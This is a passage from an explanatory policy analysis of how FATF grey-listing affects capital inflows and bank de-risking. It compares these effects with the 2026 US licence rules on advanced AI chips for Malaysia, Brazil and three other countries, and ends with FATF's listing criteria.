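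### Capital inflows around the listing date

The more recent studies use quarterly data on capital flows and let an algorithm choose the control variables. For an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, Kida and Paetzold collected data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 countries for the main estimates, 28 of which FATF had listed at some point. They generated 2,842 candidate controls from 37 basic variables, such as exchange rates, US interest rates and credit ratings, by squaring the variables, combining them and taking their changes over time.

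An ordinary regression can't cope with so many controls, so the study used lasso, a technique that penalises complexity and drops variables that add little. It ran lasso once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing. It kept every variable selected in either run, which makes it less likely that a confounder is left out, and then estimated the effect of listing in an ordinary regression with those variables as controls.

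Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a 95 percent range of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other lending each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Kida and Paetzold note that only 25 percent of the quarterly declines in emerging economies during the global financial crisis were worse.

The estimate may be too high. Quarters near a listing made up only 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few bad episodes could have a lot of influence. The estimated fall is also 7.6 percent when the event includes three quarters on either side of the listing, but only 4.8 percent when it includes one. Kida and Paetzold point out that the wider window may pick up unrelated trouble, though it may also catch investors who move early or late.

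#### The two methods of the 2026 study

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point. Their data run from 2000 to 2024 but are densest between 2005 and 2022. They asked how far flows depart from normal in the few quarters around a listing, and whether flows drop suddenly when the listing is published.

They answered the first with machine learning, starting with the same double lasso and then switching to a more flexible method. In this second version, an algorithm predicts each country's inflow in each quarter from its economic circumstances, and separately predicts how likely the country is to be near a listing. Suppose it expects inflows of 8 percent of GDP and a listing probability of 10 percent. If the country is in fact near a listing and receives 6 percent, the unexplained parts are −2 for the inflow and 0.9 for the listing. The estimated effect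 is then

effect = sum of (unexplained listing × unexplained inflow) ÷ sum of (unexplained listing)²

taken over all countries and quarters. It comes out negative if inflows tend to disappoint when a listing happens that the economic data did not predict. To stop the algorithm from simply memorising the answers, the researchers split the countries into five groups and made the predictions for each group with a model trained on the other four.

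By this method, capital inflows fell by 2.3 percent of quarterly GDP and the value of incoming bank transactions by 1.8 percent. Across all versions of the machine-learning estimates, the headline range is 1.3 to 2.6 percent. The estimated fall in foreign-exchange transactions has a margin of error several times its size.

For the second question, the researchers used a regression discontinuity in time. They fitted one straight line to a country's inflows in the quarters before its listing and another to the quarters after, then measured the gap between the lines at the listing date. Slow changes, such as a gradual loss of confidence in the government, affect the slopes of the lines and not the gap. At the listing date, capital inflows dropped by 1.43 percent of quarterly GDP and bank inflows by 1.25 percent. The drops were slightly larger, at 1.60 and 1.55 percent, when the researchers measured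 the gap at the first public announcement instead, so banks seem to react partly in advance.

They also tested whether something other than listing could explain the result. They gave countries false listing dates 500 times, drawn from other quarters in which FATF issued statements, and the estimated drops at those dates clustered around zero. Oil prices, US interest rates and market volatility did not jump at the real dates. Inflows rose when countries left the list, which also suggests that the original falls were connected to FATF.

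The design is still limited, because it uses at most nine quarters for each listing and counts the whole listing quarter as "after", even when FATF publishes in late June, near the quarter's end. In the simplest lasso regressions, which control only for fixed differences between countries and for shocks common to all of them, the effect on inflows was not statistically significant. It became significant as Lagarda and Verastegui added controls for interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. Those controls may be removing real confounding, but adding a control can also change the sample when data are missing, which is why Morse's estimate did not hold up. Lagarda and Verastegui did rerun everything on a common sample for 2010 to 2017, and they found the same pattern with more noise.

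#### Which countries drive the result

Emerging and developing economies account for most of the effect. Their capital inflows fell by 2.5 percent of quarterly GDP, against 1.2 percent in advanced economies, and their bank inflows fell by 2.1 percent, against 0.9 percent. The estimates for advanced economies are less certain because FATF has grey-listed few of them. Countries that trade more or have fewer capital controls also lost more, but the differences were smaller. For example, capital inflows fell by 2.6 percent in the more trade-dependent half of countries and 2.1 percent in the other half.

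This makes sense if the effect runs through correspondent banks, because a country that depends on foreign credit has more to lose when those banks become cautious. It fits less well with Nershi's finding that the early blacklist spared poor countries. But the two results concern different lists and outcomes, and some of the emerging economies in the newer study are fairly large and well connected.

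### An example with quarterly GDP of $50 billion

In an imaginary emerging economy that produces $50 billion a quarter, or $200 billion a year, one percent of quarterly GDP is $500 million, so the estimates for capital inflows convert as follows.

| Estimate | Percent of quarterly GDP | Amount per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold: average fall around listing | 7.6 | $3.8 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui: average fall around listing | 2.3 | $1.15 billion |
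| Lagarda and Verastegui: sudden drop at the listing date | 1.43 | $715 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui: rise at the delisting date | 0.86 | $430 million |
| Drop at listing minus rise at delisting | 0.57 | $285 million |

When FATF publishes the list, the country starts to receive $715 million less per quarter than it otherwise would. When it completes its action plan and leaves the list, quarterly inflows rise by $430 million, or 60 percent of the original drop. Across different measures and versions of the analysis, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate a recovery of roughly 40 to 70 percent, which would leave the country $215 million to $430 million short each quarter.

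The recovery percentages apply only to the sudden drop, so it would be a mistake to take 60 percent of the $1.15 billion, which also includes money that left before the listing. Multiplying a quarterly loss by the number of quarters a country stays listed would overstate the loss. Lagarda and Verastegui's annual figure for the average fall is about 0.6 percent of annual GDP, or $1.2 billion here, which is close to a single quarter's loss.

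They attribute the missing money to the cost of rebuilding relationships. A New York bank that has closed a Kenyan bank's account must vet that bank from the beginning before reopening the account, and it may decide that the fees don't justify the work. Delisting by FATF doesn't reduce that work. But the period they study ends a year after delisting, so the last $285 million may return later.

### Why the estimates disagree

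The findings differ partly because the studies cover different lists. Kudrle studied the early blacklist, which came with a set of possible countermeasures, and Morse studied the modern grey list, which has none. Kida and Paetzold count both kinds of listing as the same kind of event.

Similar losses can also look different when one study measures a stock and another measures a flow. Suppose that banks in the $200 billion economy owe foreigners $40 billion. The 3 percent fall in Case-Ruchala and Nance's full sample, which they treat as no effect, would be $1.2 billion. Lagarda and Verastegui describe a yearly loss of the same size as economically meaningful. The $40 billion is invented and the two measures cover different things, but "no significant effect" and "a significant fall" may be less contradictory than they sound.

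The gap between the IMF estimate and the 2026 one is harder to explain. It may be because Kida and Paetzold controlled for the year but not for each quarter, even though many listings fell in early 2010 and global finance was changing from one quarter to the next. The IMF sample's large share of emerging economies is a less likely explanation, because Lagarda and Verastegui's figure for emerging economies alone is still only 2.5 percent. Kida and Paetzold's narrowest window gives a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 8.1 percent, which includes the 2026 figure.

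Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate deserves the most weight because it covers more listings than the IMF study, and because inflows drop when a country is listed and partly recover when it is delisted. Listing seems to reduce inflows to a typical emerging economy by 1 to 3 percent of quarterly GDP. The evidence that listing makes money leave a country is weaker, since the studies disagree on whether outflows rise or fall when FATF publishes the list. None of them supports the claim that listing cuts a country off from foreign money.

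A fall in flows doesn't necessarily mean that crime fell, because Lagarda and Verastegui could not tell honest transactions from dirty ones. They stress that the channels they measured mainly carry ordinary trade and investment. Some of the missing money may also have moved to informal transfer businesses or cryptocurrency, which their data don't cover. Kida and Paetzold looked for such a shift in the unexplained part of each country's balance of payments and found a slight rise, too small to account for most of the fall. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny found that FATF evaluations raised the detection of laundering cases by 37 percent but had no measurable effect on fraud or trafficking.

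### Warnings, liability and licences

A bank that gains nothing by heeding the grey list may still turn away a paying customer because it fears its own regulator. Case-Ruchala and Nance's informants said they had to show regulators that their screening software included the FATF list, even if the software gave it no special weight. Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, found that laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Nershi attributes the early blacklist's success more to pressure from FATF's powerful members, who could restrict business with listed countries, than to investors leaving on their own.

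The same should hold for computing power. Suppose that in November 2026 the United States had merely stated publicly that Malaysia posed a high risk of diversion. A data centre in Johor with a well-paying tenant would have lost rent by asking awkward questions, and would have gained from asking them only if it expected a penalty for serving the wrong customer. Some operators would have become more careful, particularly those that need more American chips, but others would probably have kept their tenants.

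A licence requirement applies even when the exporter considers the buyer perfectly safe, although companies can still break the law or find a way around it. BIS's warning to governments that tolerate evasion is closer to a grey listing, and will influence data centres only as far as their operators believe BIS will act on it.

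## Who loses access when banks or cloud providers avoid a whole country?

A bank that fears a penalty can investigate a doubtful customer or refuse them, and refusing is often cheaper. Many of the customers it refuses, such as charities, money transfer shops and banks in small countries, bring in too little revenue to cover the cost of checking them, and they are not necessarily the most likely to launder money. The same reasoning suggests that small, lawful buyers of AI chips will have trouble too, but the evidence on chip buyers is only a few weeks old.

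### Why small customers go first

A bank gains from keeping an account only if

yearly margin > cost of checks + (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

The margin from a customer grows with its business, but much of the cost of checking that customer is fixed. Whether an organisation moves $50,000 a year or $50 million, someone has to establish who runs it, read its accounts and write up a file.

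A hypothetical bank has two customers with business in a grey-listed country. One is a charity that pays for a clinic there and earns the bank $1,500 a year. The other is a commodity trader that earns it $400,000 a year. The bank estimates the annual chance of a fine at 1 in 200,000 for the charity and 1 in 500 for the trader. After a scandal, the regulator doubles the fine from $20 million to $40 million, and the bank responds by keeping much more detailed records on every customer.

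| Per year | Charity, before | Charity, after | Trader, before | Trader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | $1,500 | $1,500 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of checks | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected fine | $100 | $200 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit or loss | $400 | −$1,200 | $350,000 | $295,000 |

The bank closes the charity's account and keeps the trader's, although the trader is 400 times as likely to get the bank fined.

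The higher fine causes little of this directly. It costs the bank $100 a year on the charity's account and $40,000 on the trader's, and the bank would have kept both accounts if it hadn't increased its checks. The extra $1,500 of checking makes the charity's account not worth keeping. The bank does this checking because it now has more to lose if an examiner finds a thin file.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because no bank can say precisely how likely it is to be penalized. HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly because Mexican drug traffickers had laundered money through its accounts. If the bank in the example thinks the charity's risk might be as high as 1 in 10,000, the expected fine becomes $4,000. Research might show that the risk is much lower, but it would cost more than the account earns.

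The bank could instead charge the charity another $1,200 a year, and some banks do raise their fees. But an honest charity may be unable to afford that, while a launderer would gladly pay it, so a high fee can leave the bank with worse customers.

A similar calculation explains why banks leave whole countries. To serve a country's banks properly, a correspondent bank needs people who know the country's company register, its regulator and perhaps its language. If that costs $300,000 a year and the country's three banks bring in $250,000 between them, the correspondent will drop all three, including any with excellent controls. A country with 30 such banks would bring in $2.5 million and keep its service. A grey listing raises the cost of serving any country, but it is more likely to make a small one unprofitable to serve.

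### Correspondent banking since 2011

The best data come from SWIFT through the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar (2020) used them in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* to show that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of the payments going through them rose. The average value handled by each correspondent therefore rose by roughly a quarter or more. The committee's later updates showed the number of correspondents still falling.

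Correspondent banks pulled back in almost every region. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, was worried enough to start an action plan in 2015. Its data reports recorded the decline and a growing reliance on the banks that remained. A country with one correspondent left can still make payments, but it has no alternative if that bank leaves too.

Rice and her co-authors found that banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. That fits with banks avoiding risk, but it doesn't show that they judged the risk well, because a country's average is weak evidence about any one bank there. Some of the decline also wasn't de-risking, since some banks merged and others left a business that had never earned them much.

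The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main reason banks drop customers. In the arithmetic above, this is hard to separate from fear of regulators, because compliance costs turned a small profit into a loss. The Treasury found that the customers most often affected were small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in risky places, and foreign banks with few correspondent transactions.

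### Exporters, migrants and charities

The strongest evidence of harm concerns trade. In *Broken Relationships*, Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz used confidential data to identify banks in emerging Europe that had lost their correspondent banks as enforcement against financial crime became stricter, then tracked those banks' business customers. These firms exported less, and some stopped exporting altogether. Higher domestic sales made up only part of the loss, so their revenue and employment fell.

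This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, because firms in the same country used different banks. The affected firms had not been accused of anything, but their bank's foreign partner had left. Borchert and her co-authors studied the loss of correspondent banks, which can happen without a FATF listing. Their result therefore shows what follows if a listing drives correspondents away, not how often that happens.

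There is better evidence on the closure of money transfer companies' bank accounts than on remittances, the money that migrants send home. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest money transfer company serving Somalia, that it would close its account. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction from the High Court in London, and they settled the following year. A World Bank survey for the G20 in 2015 found that 28 percent of money transfer companies, and 45 percent of their agents, could no longer get bank accounts. Companies that had lost an account had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

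Recorded remittances to developing countries nevertheless rose over the decade, so the closures did not stop migrants from sending money. They probably made some routes slower or more expensive and pushed some senders towards couriers carrying cash. These changes are serious for a family in Mogadishu, but they aren't visible in global totals.

Charities report similar problems. Sue Eckert, Kay Guinane and Andrea Hall (2017), in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, surveyed 305 American charities that work abroad. Two thirds had trouble with banks, most commonly delayed transfers, higher fees and unusual requests for documents. Only about 6 percent had lost an account. Delay is far more common than refusal, but it can be nearly as harmful when the transfer pays for food or fuel. About 42 percent had carried cash instead, which is harder to trace than a bank transfer and so works against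 the purpose of the rules.

### FATF's reply

FATF says banks that avoid a whole country are misapplying its standards, which call for case-by-case assessment. It made this point in October 2014, and in 2016 it clarified that a correspondent bank does not have to check every customer of the bank it serves. Its 2021 review of the unintended consequences of its standards covered de-risking, financial exclusion, the undue targeting of charities and damage to human rights. FATF blamed much of this on governments and banks that had not applied the risk-based approach properly, but accepted that de-risking also had other causes, including profit.

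FATF is right about what its standards say, but a bank weighs FATF's guidance against what its own examiner will do. The US Government Accountability Office (2018), in *Bank Secrecy Act*, estimated that 80 percent of banks along the border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew heavier oversight. FATF's guidance that banks should assess such customers individually does not reduce that oversight or pay for the assessments.

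Little evidence suggests that the early guidance changed banks' behaviour. The number of correspondents kept falling after 2014 and after 2016, and the US Treasury still described the same problem in 2023. The decline might have been faster without the guidance, but nobody has identified a group of banks that reversed course because of it.

FATF's 2025 changes are more promising because they address the cost of checking. In February it revised its standards so that governments must allow and encourage simpler checks where risk is low, and in June it published new guidance on financial inclusion. If simpler checks on the charity cost $800, its account would earn the bank $500 a year even with the doubled fine. But the bank will use simpler checks only if it trusts its examiner to accept the shorter file. Banks have had less than two years to respond, and governments still have to put the change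 into national rules, so it is too early to judge.

### Small buyers of chips

Non-American buyers in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries now need a licence for advanced chips. Much of the licensing work is the same for a small order as for a large one, just as much of the work on a bank's customer file is the same for a small customer as for a large one. There are no data yet on small chip buyers, so what follows about them is inferred from banking.

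Suppose a reseller earns 5 percent on chips costing $40,000 each, and spends $20,000 on investigating a buyer and applying for a licence.

| Invented buyer | Order | Reseller's margin | Margin after licence costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Jakarta | 8 chips, $320,000 | $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| University in Campinas | 64 chips, $2.56 million | $128,000 | $108,000 |
| Cloud company in Johor | 2,000 chips, $80 million | $4 million | $3.98 million |

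The start-up fares worst, as the charity did, and it is also the least plausible threat. If its chips are H100s, they have about 1 percent of the computing power that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese groups without a licence. But the start-up can solve its problem more easily, because paying the whole $20,000 would add about 6 percent to its bill, whereas the charity would have had to pay the bank nearly twice as much. Small buyers are therefore more likely to face delays and higher prices than outright refusal.

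Buyers who need a licence may also have to wait longer, because when chips are scarce a seller will prefer a customer who doesn't need one. US agencies are supposed to settle an application or escalate it within 90 days. That delay matters little to a university planning a machine for next year, but it could use up much of a start-up's cash. The Diffusion Rule, which drew many protests, let buyers place small orders without a licence. That allowance appears to have ended with the rest of the rule, so a small laboratory in Brazil may now face stricter controls than it would have under the rule.

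Brazil's science ministry and the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing plan to spend about 1 billion reais on computing for AI, which could require thousands of advanced chips (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*). The new US rule restricting chip sales to Brazil doesn't mention or suspend the project. But it doesn't treat public institutions separately, so Brazil may have to wait for US approval even after it has found the money and chosen a supplier. Queiroz notes that BIS named no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gave no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil.

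Some renters could lose access too. Morrison Foerster's description of the limit suggests that all of a data centre's customers from arms-embargoed countries share one allowance of 12 million TPP. If so, a small Lebanese software firm would share the allowance with a Chinese technology giant, since both countries are in that group. An operator near the limit would presumably keep the tenant that pays the most.

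### The advantage for American clouds

A university or start-up that cannot easily buy chips may still be able to rent them from an American company's data centre in São Paulo or Johor. For many users this is a good substitute, so the loss of access is smaller than the table suggests. Renting is not an alternative for local cloud companies, because they compete with the American company.

Suppose a Malaysian and an American operator each plan to open a data centre with 10,000 chips, renting out each chip at $2 an hour. If the Malaysian operator has to wait 90 days for a licence while its data centre stands empty, it loses $43 million in rent. Applying well in advance would reduce that loss, but the operator would still have to tell its customers and lenders that the chips might not come, while the American operator could promise them a date.

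A security argument for the difference is that American courts can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, and that the exemption requires monthly reports. According to Queiroz, these must identify the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities, and the recipients and other parties. But a well-run Malaysian operator cannot use the exemption even if it is willing to file identical reports, so it cannot earn equal treatment through good controls. BIS wrote the preference for one group of providers into the rule, whereas in banking, business shifted towards large correspondents as a by-product of compliance costs.

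BIS states that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. A shift from Brazilian to American clouds is compatible with that aim, whether or not anybody intended it, but fits badly with Brazil's own. Brazil's government created the Redata tax incentive scheme to attract data centres, and Queiroz warns that Brazilian companies may now face higher barriers than American-owned rivals that make the same investment. Renting from an American company also partly defeats the aim of a government that wants sensitive data on machines it controls.

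Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, criticized the Diffusion Rule's middle tier in February 2025, arguing that customers in those countries feared a shortage of American AI technology and would look elsewhere, which would likely benefit China. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would hold back innovation and growth worldwide. Two European commissioners objected that the rule treated some EU members as less trustworthy than others, although all belong to a single market.

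These companies, including Nvidia, had sales to lose, but their point about lawful customers was fair, since most organisations in Poland or Brazil that want chips have no connection to China. The November rule addresses the part of their complaint about American clouds, which no longer face a limit on how much of their compute they put in each middle-tier country. It does not help Brazilian or Malaysian cloud companies, which have far less influence in Washington.

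### Reactions since November 2026

Investors reacted within a day. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to the data centre business, fell by as much as 19.35 percent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia. The fall reflects what investors expected and doesn't show that any data centre had lost chips or tenants.

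Malaysia has a lot at stake, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent, or 123.5 billion ringgit, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A property consultant there told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers or without a clear way to comply with US rules might struggle to get funding. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never be built.

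The gloomier estimate comes from one anonymous person, but it rests on a specific argument that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients. Other sources told Mustaffa that exposure would vary because Malaysian data centres also host ordinary applications such as social media and online shopping.

In the short run, lawful users might gain from the fall in rental prices. If Chinese tenants leave Johor, a Malaysian start-up can rent the chips they gave up, perhaps at a discount. In banking, by contrast, closing one customer's account does not free up capacity that another customer needs. The benefit would fade if operators then cancelled planned data centres, leaving less compute for everyone later.

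Governments mostly asked questions and tried to protect investment. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But his ministry wasn't yet sure what compliance meant. He was asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the status of data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had official word from Washington (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Industry leaders wanted clearer guidance and help for affected companies (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026).

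Vague rules encourage de-risking, because an operator that doesn't know which customers are allowed has a reason to refuse all the doubtful ones. Malaysia's later instruction not to serve seven blacklisted companies gives operators much less reason to do this, because they can obey it by checking seven names and don't need to turn away anyone else.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept that American companies making chips in the country could export them only to the United States. But it would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had put this position to President Trump in Manila. His remarks dealt with factories and investment more than with renting compute,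 so they don't show how far Malaysia will help enforce the limits on Chinese tenants.

Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that Brazil's government was assessing the effects of the US restrictions on chip imports. Brazil also hopes to sell computing power to foreigners. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* gives the example of a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Choosing which videos to show TikTok users may fall under the exemption for recommender systems, but training a large language model there would not.

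EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the rule. According to The Straits Times, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called American claims that the country had excess capacity "misguided and wrong".

The early reports cover share prices, financing and tenants with Chinese connections, but do not describe a university or start-up that tried to buy chips and failed. Such cases would take time to appear, since licence applications made in late November could still be pending in February. Morrison Foerster also note a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments in transit, which would have delayed the first effects for some buyers.

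### Are large cloud contracts easier to vet?

The best reason to expect less de-risking in compute than in banking is the size of the contracts. A large bank has millions of accounts, many of which earn it a few dollars a year, while a data centre may have a handful of major tenants. At $2 an hour, a customer that rents 700 H100s all year pays about $12 million. The operator could spend $100,000 vetting the customer, including lawyers, company records and a visit to its offices, and that would be less than 1 percent of the revenue.

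This argument is convincing for the largest contracts, where the cost of checking should almost never be the reason to refuse a tenant. The threshold gives smaller renters some protection. A customer with eight chips cannot come close to 12 million TPP alone, so the operator can know less about it.

But besides the fixed cost of checking, the operator has to consider the risk to its other business. Those 700 H100s amount to about 11 million TPP, so the operator could rent them to a Chinese company without a licence if it had no other such customers. Suppose the contract would make it $4 million a year, and it also plans an expansion that depends on American chips and is worth $60 million a year in profit. If it sees a 10 percent chance that BIS will object to the tenant and block the expansion, the expected loss is $6 million a year and it should refuse, even though the contract is legal.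 An investigation that reduced the chance to 2 percent would cut the expected loss to $1.2 million and make the tenant worth accepting.

Large tenants can therefore suffer from de-risking too, but for a different reason than the charity. The operator can easily afford to investigate them, but will refuse them if the investigation cannot settle its doubts. The argument about contract size applies only to renting. The licence for chip sales to the five countries covers the Jakarta start-up's eight chips as well as the Johor cloud company's 2,000, and the start-up has much less money to prove it is harmless.

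## How are countries chosen for a list, and do their reforms work?

Small buyers in Indonesia face a licence requirement because BIS named Indonesia, and they can't change that themselves. Their government might be able to, if it knew which faults had put the country on the list and how to get off it. FATF gives listed countries this information, but BIS so far mostly has not. Even so, countries on FATF's list have sometimes fixed what the assessors measure without much visible effect on crime, and chip rules could easily have the same result.

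### FATF's selection criteria

The scores in a country's evaluation decide whether FATF considers it for listing. In the round that ran from 2014 to 2024, which produced most of the present grey list, any one of these results was enough:

- "partially compliant" or worse on 20 of the 40 standards
- "partially compliant" or worse on three of six core standards, which include customer checks, reports of suspicious transactions, and laws that make money laundering a crime
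- "low" on six of the 11 effectiveness outcomes
- "low" or "moderate" on nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them "low"

A country with flawless laws could therefore still qualify if the assessors thought the laws achieved little.

FATF also considers how much a country matters to the financial system. Its members approved new criteria for this in June 2024, which FATF (2024) presented as part of an effort to make listing fairer and recognise the poorest countries' limited capacity. Under the version FATF (2024) announced in October, a country with poor enough scores has priority for review if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income (unless it has only one or two banks), or if its financial sector is larger than $10 billion, up from $5 billion in the previous round.

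FATF now leaves out countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, unless it agrees that one poses a significant risk. Such a country may get two years, instead of the usual one, to make progress before a public listing. Six of the 18 countries on the grey list (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) had least-developed status when FATF listed them. The new criteria apply only to the new round of evaluations, so these six still have to finish their action plans.

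Leaving the poorest countries off the list leaves some weak controls in place, and launderers look for these. But $500 million would be hard to hide in a country whose banks hold $2 billion in total. An action plan may also take staff away from more urgent work in a government with few trained prosecutors.

### Is the selection biased?

In June 2025, FATF's lists included 12 African countries but only three jurisdictions in the Global North (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands), according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. The African total has since fallen to four. Côte d'Ivoire, one of the countries removed, took two years to leave the grey list, according to The Rio Times' *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List* (2026).

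Fracassi, Lee and Roukny studied FATF evaluations and found that a country's wealth and size were the main predictors of its compliance. They suggest that the reason is fixed costs. A small country needs a company register, a financial intelligence unit and bank supervisors just as a large one does, but has fewer taxpayers to pay for them. Any list based on these scores will therefore contain many poor countries, even if the assessors treat every country alike.

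A stronger criticism is that the test ignores how much dirty money a country handles. Every country above the $10 billion threshold faces the same pass mark, whether its financial sector holds $11 billion or $20 trillion. FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States rated it non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership and gave it the lowest effectiveness score for preventing the misuse of companies. That one "low" score was far short of the six that would have triggered a review, even though an anonymous company in Delaware can move much more money than one in Vientiane. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told a trade publication that FATF should combine its leniency towards poor countries with higher standards for international financial centres. RUSI reproduced his comment in *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure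 on Poorer Countries* (2024).

FATF has become more even-handed towards its own members. The reviews behind its first list covered only places outside its membership, but since 2010 it has grey-listed Greece, Argentina, Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, all members. Under the 2024 criteria, a member with bad scores has priority for review however small its banks are. No member is on the list now, although Kuwait is on it and belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is a member as a bloc. FATF has never grey-listed the United States, China, Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom, though it publicly criticised Japan in 2014 for failing to fix its laws.

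FATF's members decide by consensus, so diplomacy can affect the outcome. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, credited the Indian government with keeping Pakistan on the grey list, and Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that this proved India was politicising FATF. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on either list despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The numerical thresholds make it hard to grey-list a country with good scores for political reasons. They do much less to stop powerful members from protecting a friend, so political bias seems more likely to keep a country off the lists than to put one on.

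### The five countries in the compute rule

BIS did not publish comparable scores when it chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026. The summary of its rule gives the same reason for all five, a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, while the background section calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, because a risk can be higher than normal and still acceptable. A reader would need to know the normal level of risk to check the first claim, and the highest level BIS accepts to check the second.

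Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not set out its evidence country by country. Singapore is a hub for distributing technology, Malaysia and Thailand have complicated electronics supply chains, and Brazil is a large market, but as the article says, none of this shows that a country tolerates smuggling. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms have used, which explains the choice of Southeast Asian countries better than the choice of Brazil.

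The public evidence is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed, the company under suspicion, is based in Singapore, and Malaysian police have been investigating an alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to a report linked in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). BIS may know more than it has published, and it has good reason to keep some things secret, because smugglers who learn which route investigators are watching will use another. FATF rarely has this problem because it mostly judges laws, court statistics and supervision, which a government can discuss openly.

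BIS could still publish what a country must do to be removed, since that wouldn't reveal any intelligence. The rule's summary explains who can add countries but describes no steps for leaving the list. BIS can amend the rule, and affected governments can ask for such steps in their comments on it.

Malaysia has to guess what would satisfy the US government. It could prosecute smugglers, inspect data centres or turn away Chinese tenants, all of which have drawbacks, or it could bargain over something unrelated, such as tariffs. When Bulgaria's government asked for money to repair its company register, it could tell parliament that the repair was an item on FATF's plan and that completing the plan would lead to removal from the list. A Malaysian minister who wants money for chip inspectors has no such US plan to cite and cannot promise a similar result.

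### Laws passed and results achieved

Listing does seem to make governments legislate. Morse's 2019 article, which introduced the idea of market enforcement, also found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime in the form FATF requires faster than comparable unlisted countries did. Case-Ruchala and Nance's criticism of her estimate for bank liabilities does not affect this finding, because a finance minister may hurry a bill through parliament for fear of losing foreign money even if the real loss would be small. Some of the difference may come from selection, though, since governments on the grey list have already promised to reform.

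Evaluations have a similar effect on countries in general. Fracassi and colleagues found that more than 85 percent of the improvement in compliance scores came in the roughly three years between a country's evaluation and its follow-up report, and less than 15 percent in the seven or so years before the next evaluation. That is about 28 percent of the total improvement per year before the follow-up report and 2 percent per year afterwards. The contrast may be too strong, because FATF revises its standards at the start of each round, so a country that keeps improving between rounds can get the same score on a harder test.

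By FATF's own figures, countries' results lag far behind their laws. In its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF judged that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent had only low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. And 52 percent had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 percent met the effectiveness requirements.

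Part of this gap is delay. A country that sets up a register of company owners this year will need several more years to check the entries, train investigators and bring a case to court. Another part is compliance gaming, which means meeting the test without producing the result it is meant to measure. A government can do this without lying, for example by passing a model law without funding its enforcement, or by ordering banks to file more reports of suspicious transactions and leaving them unread.

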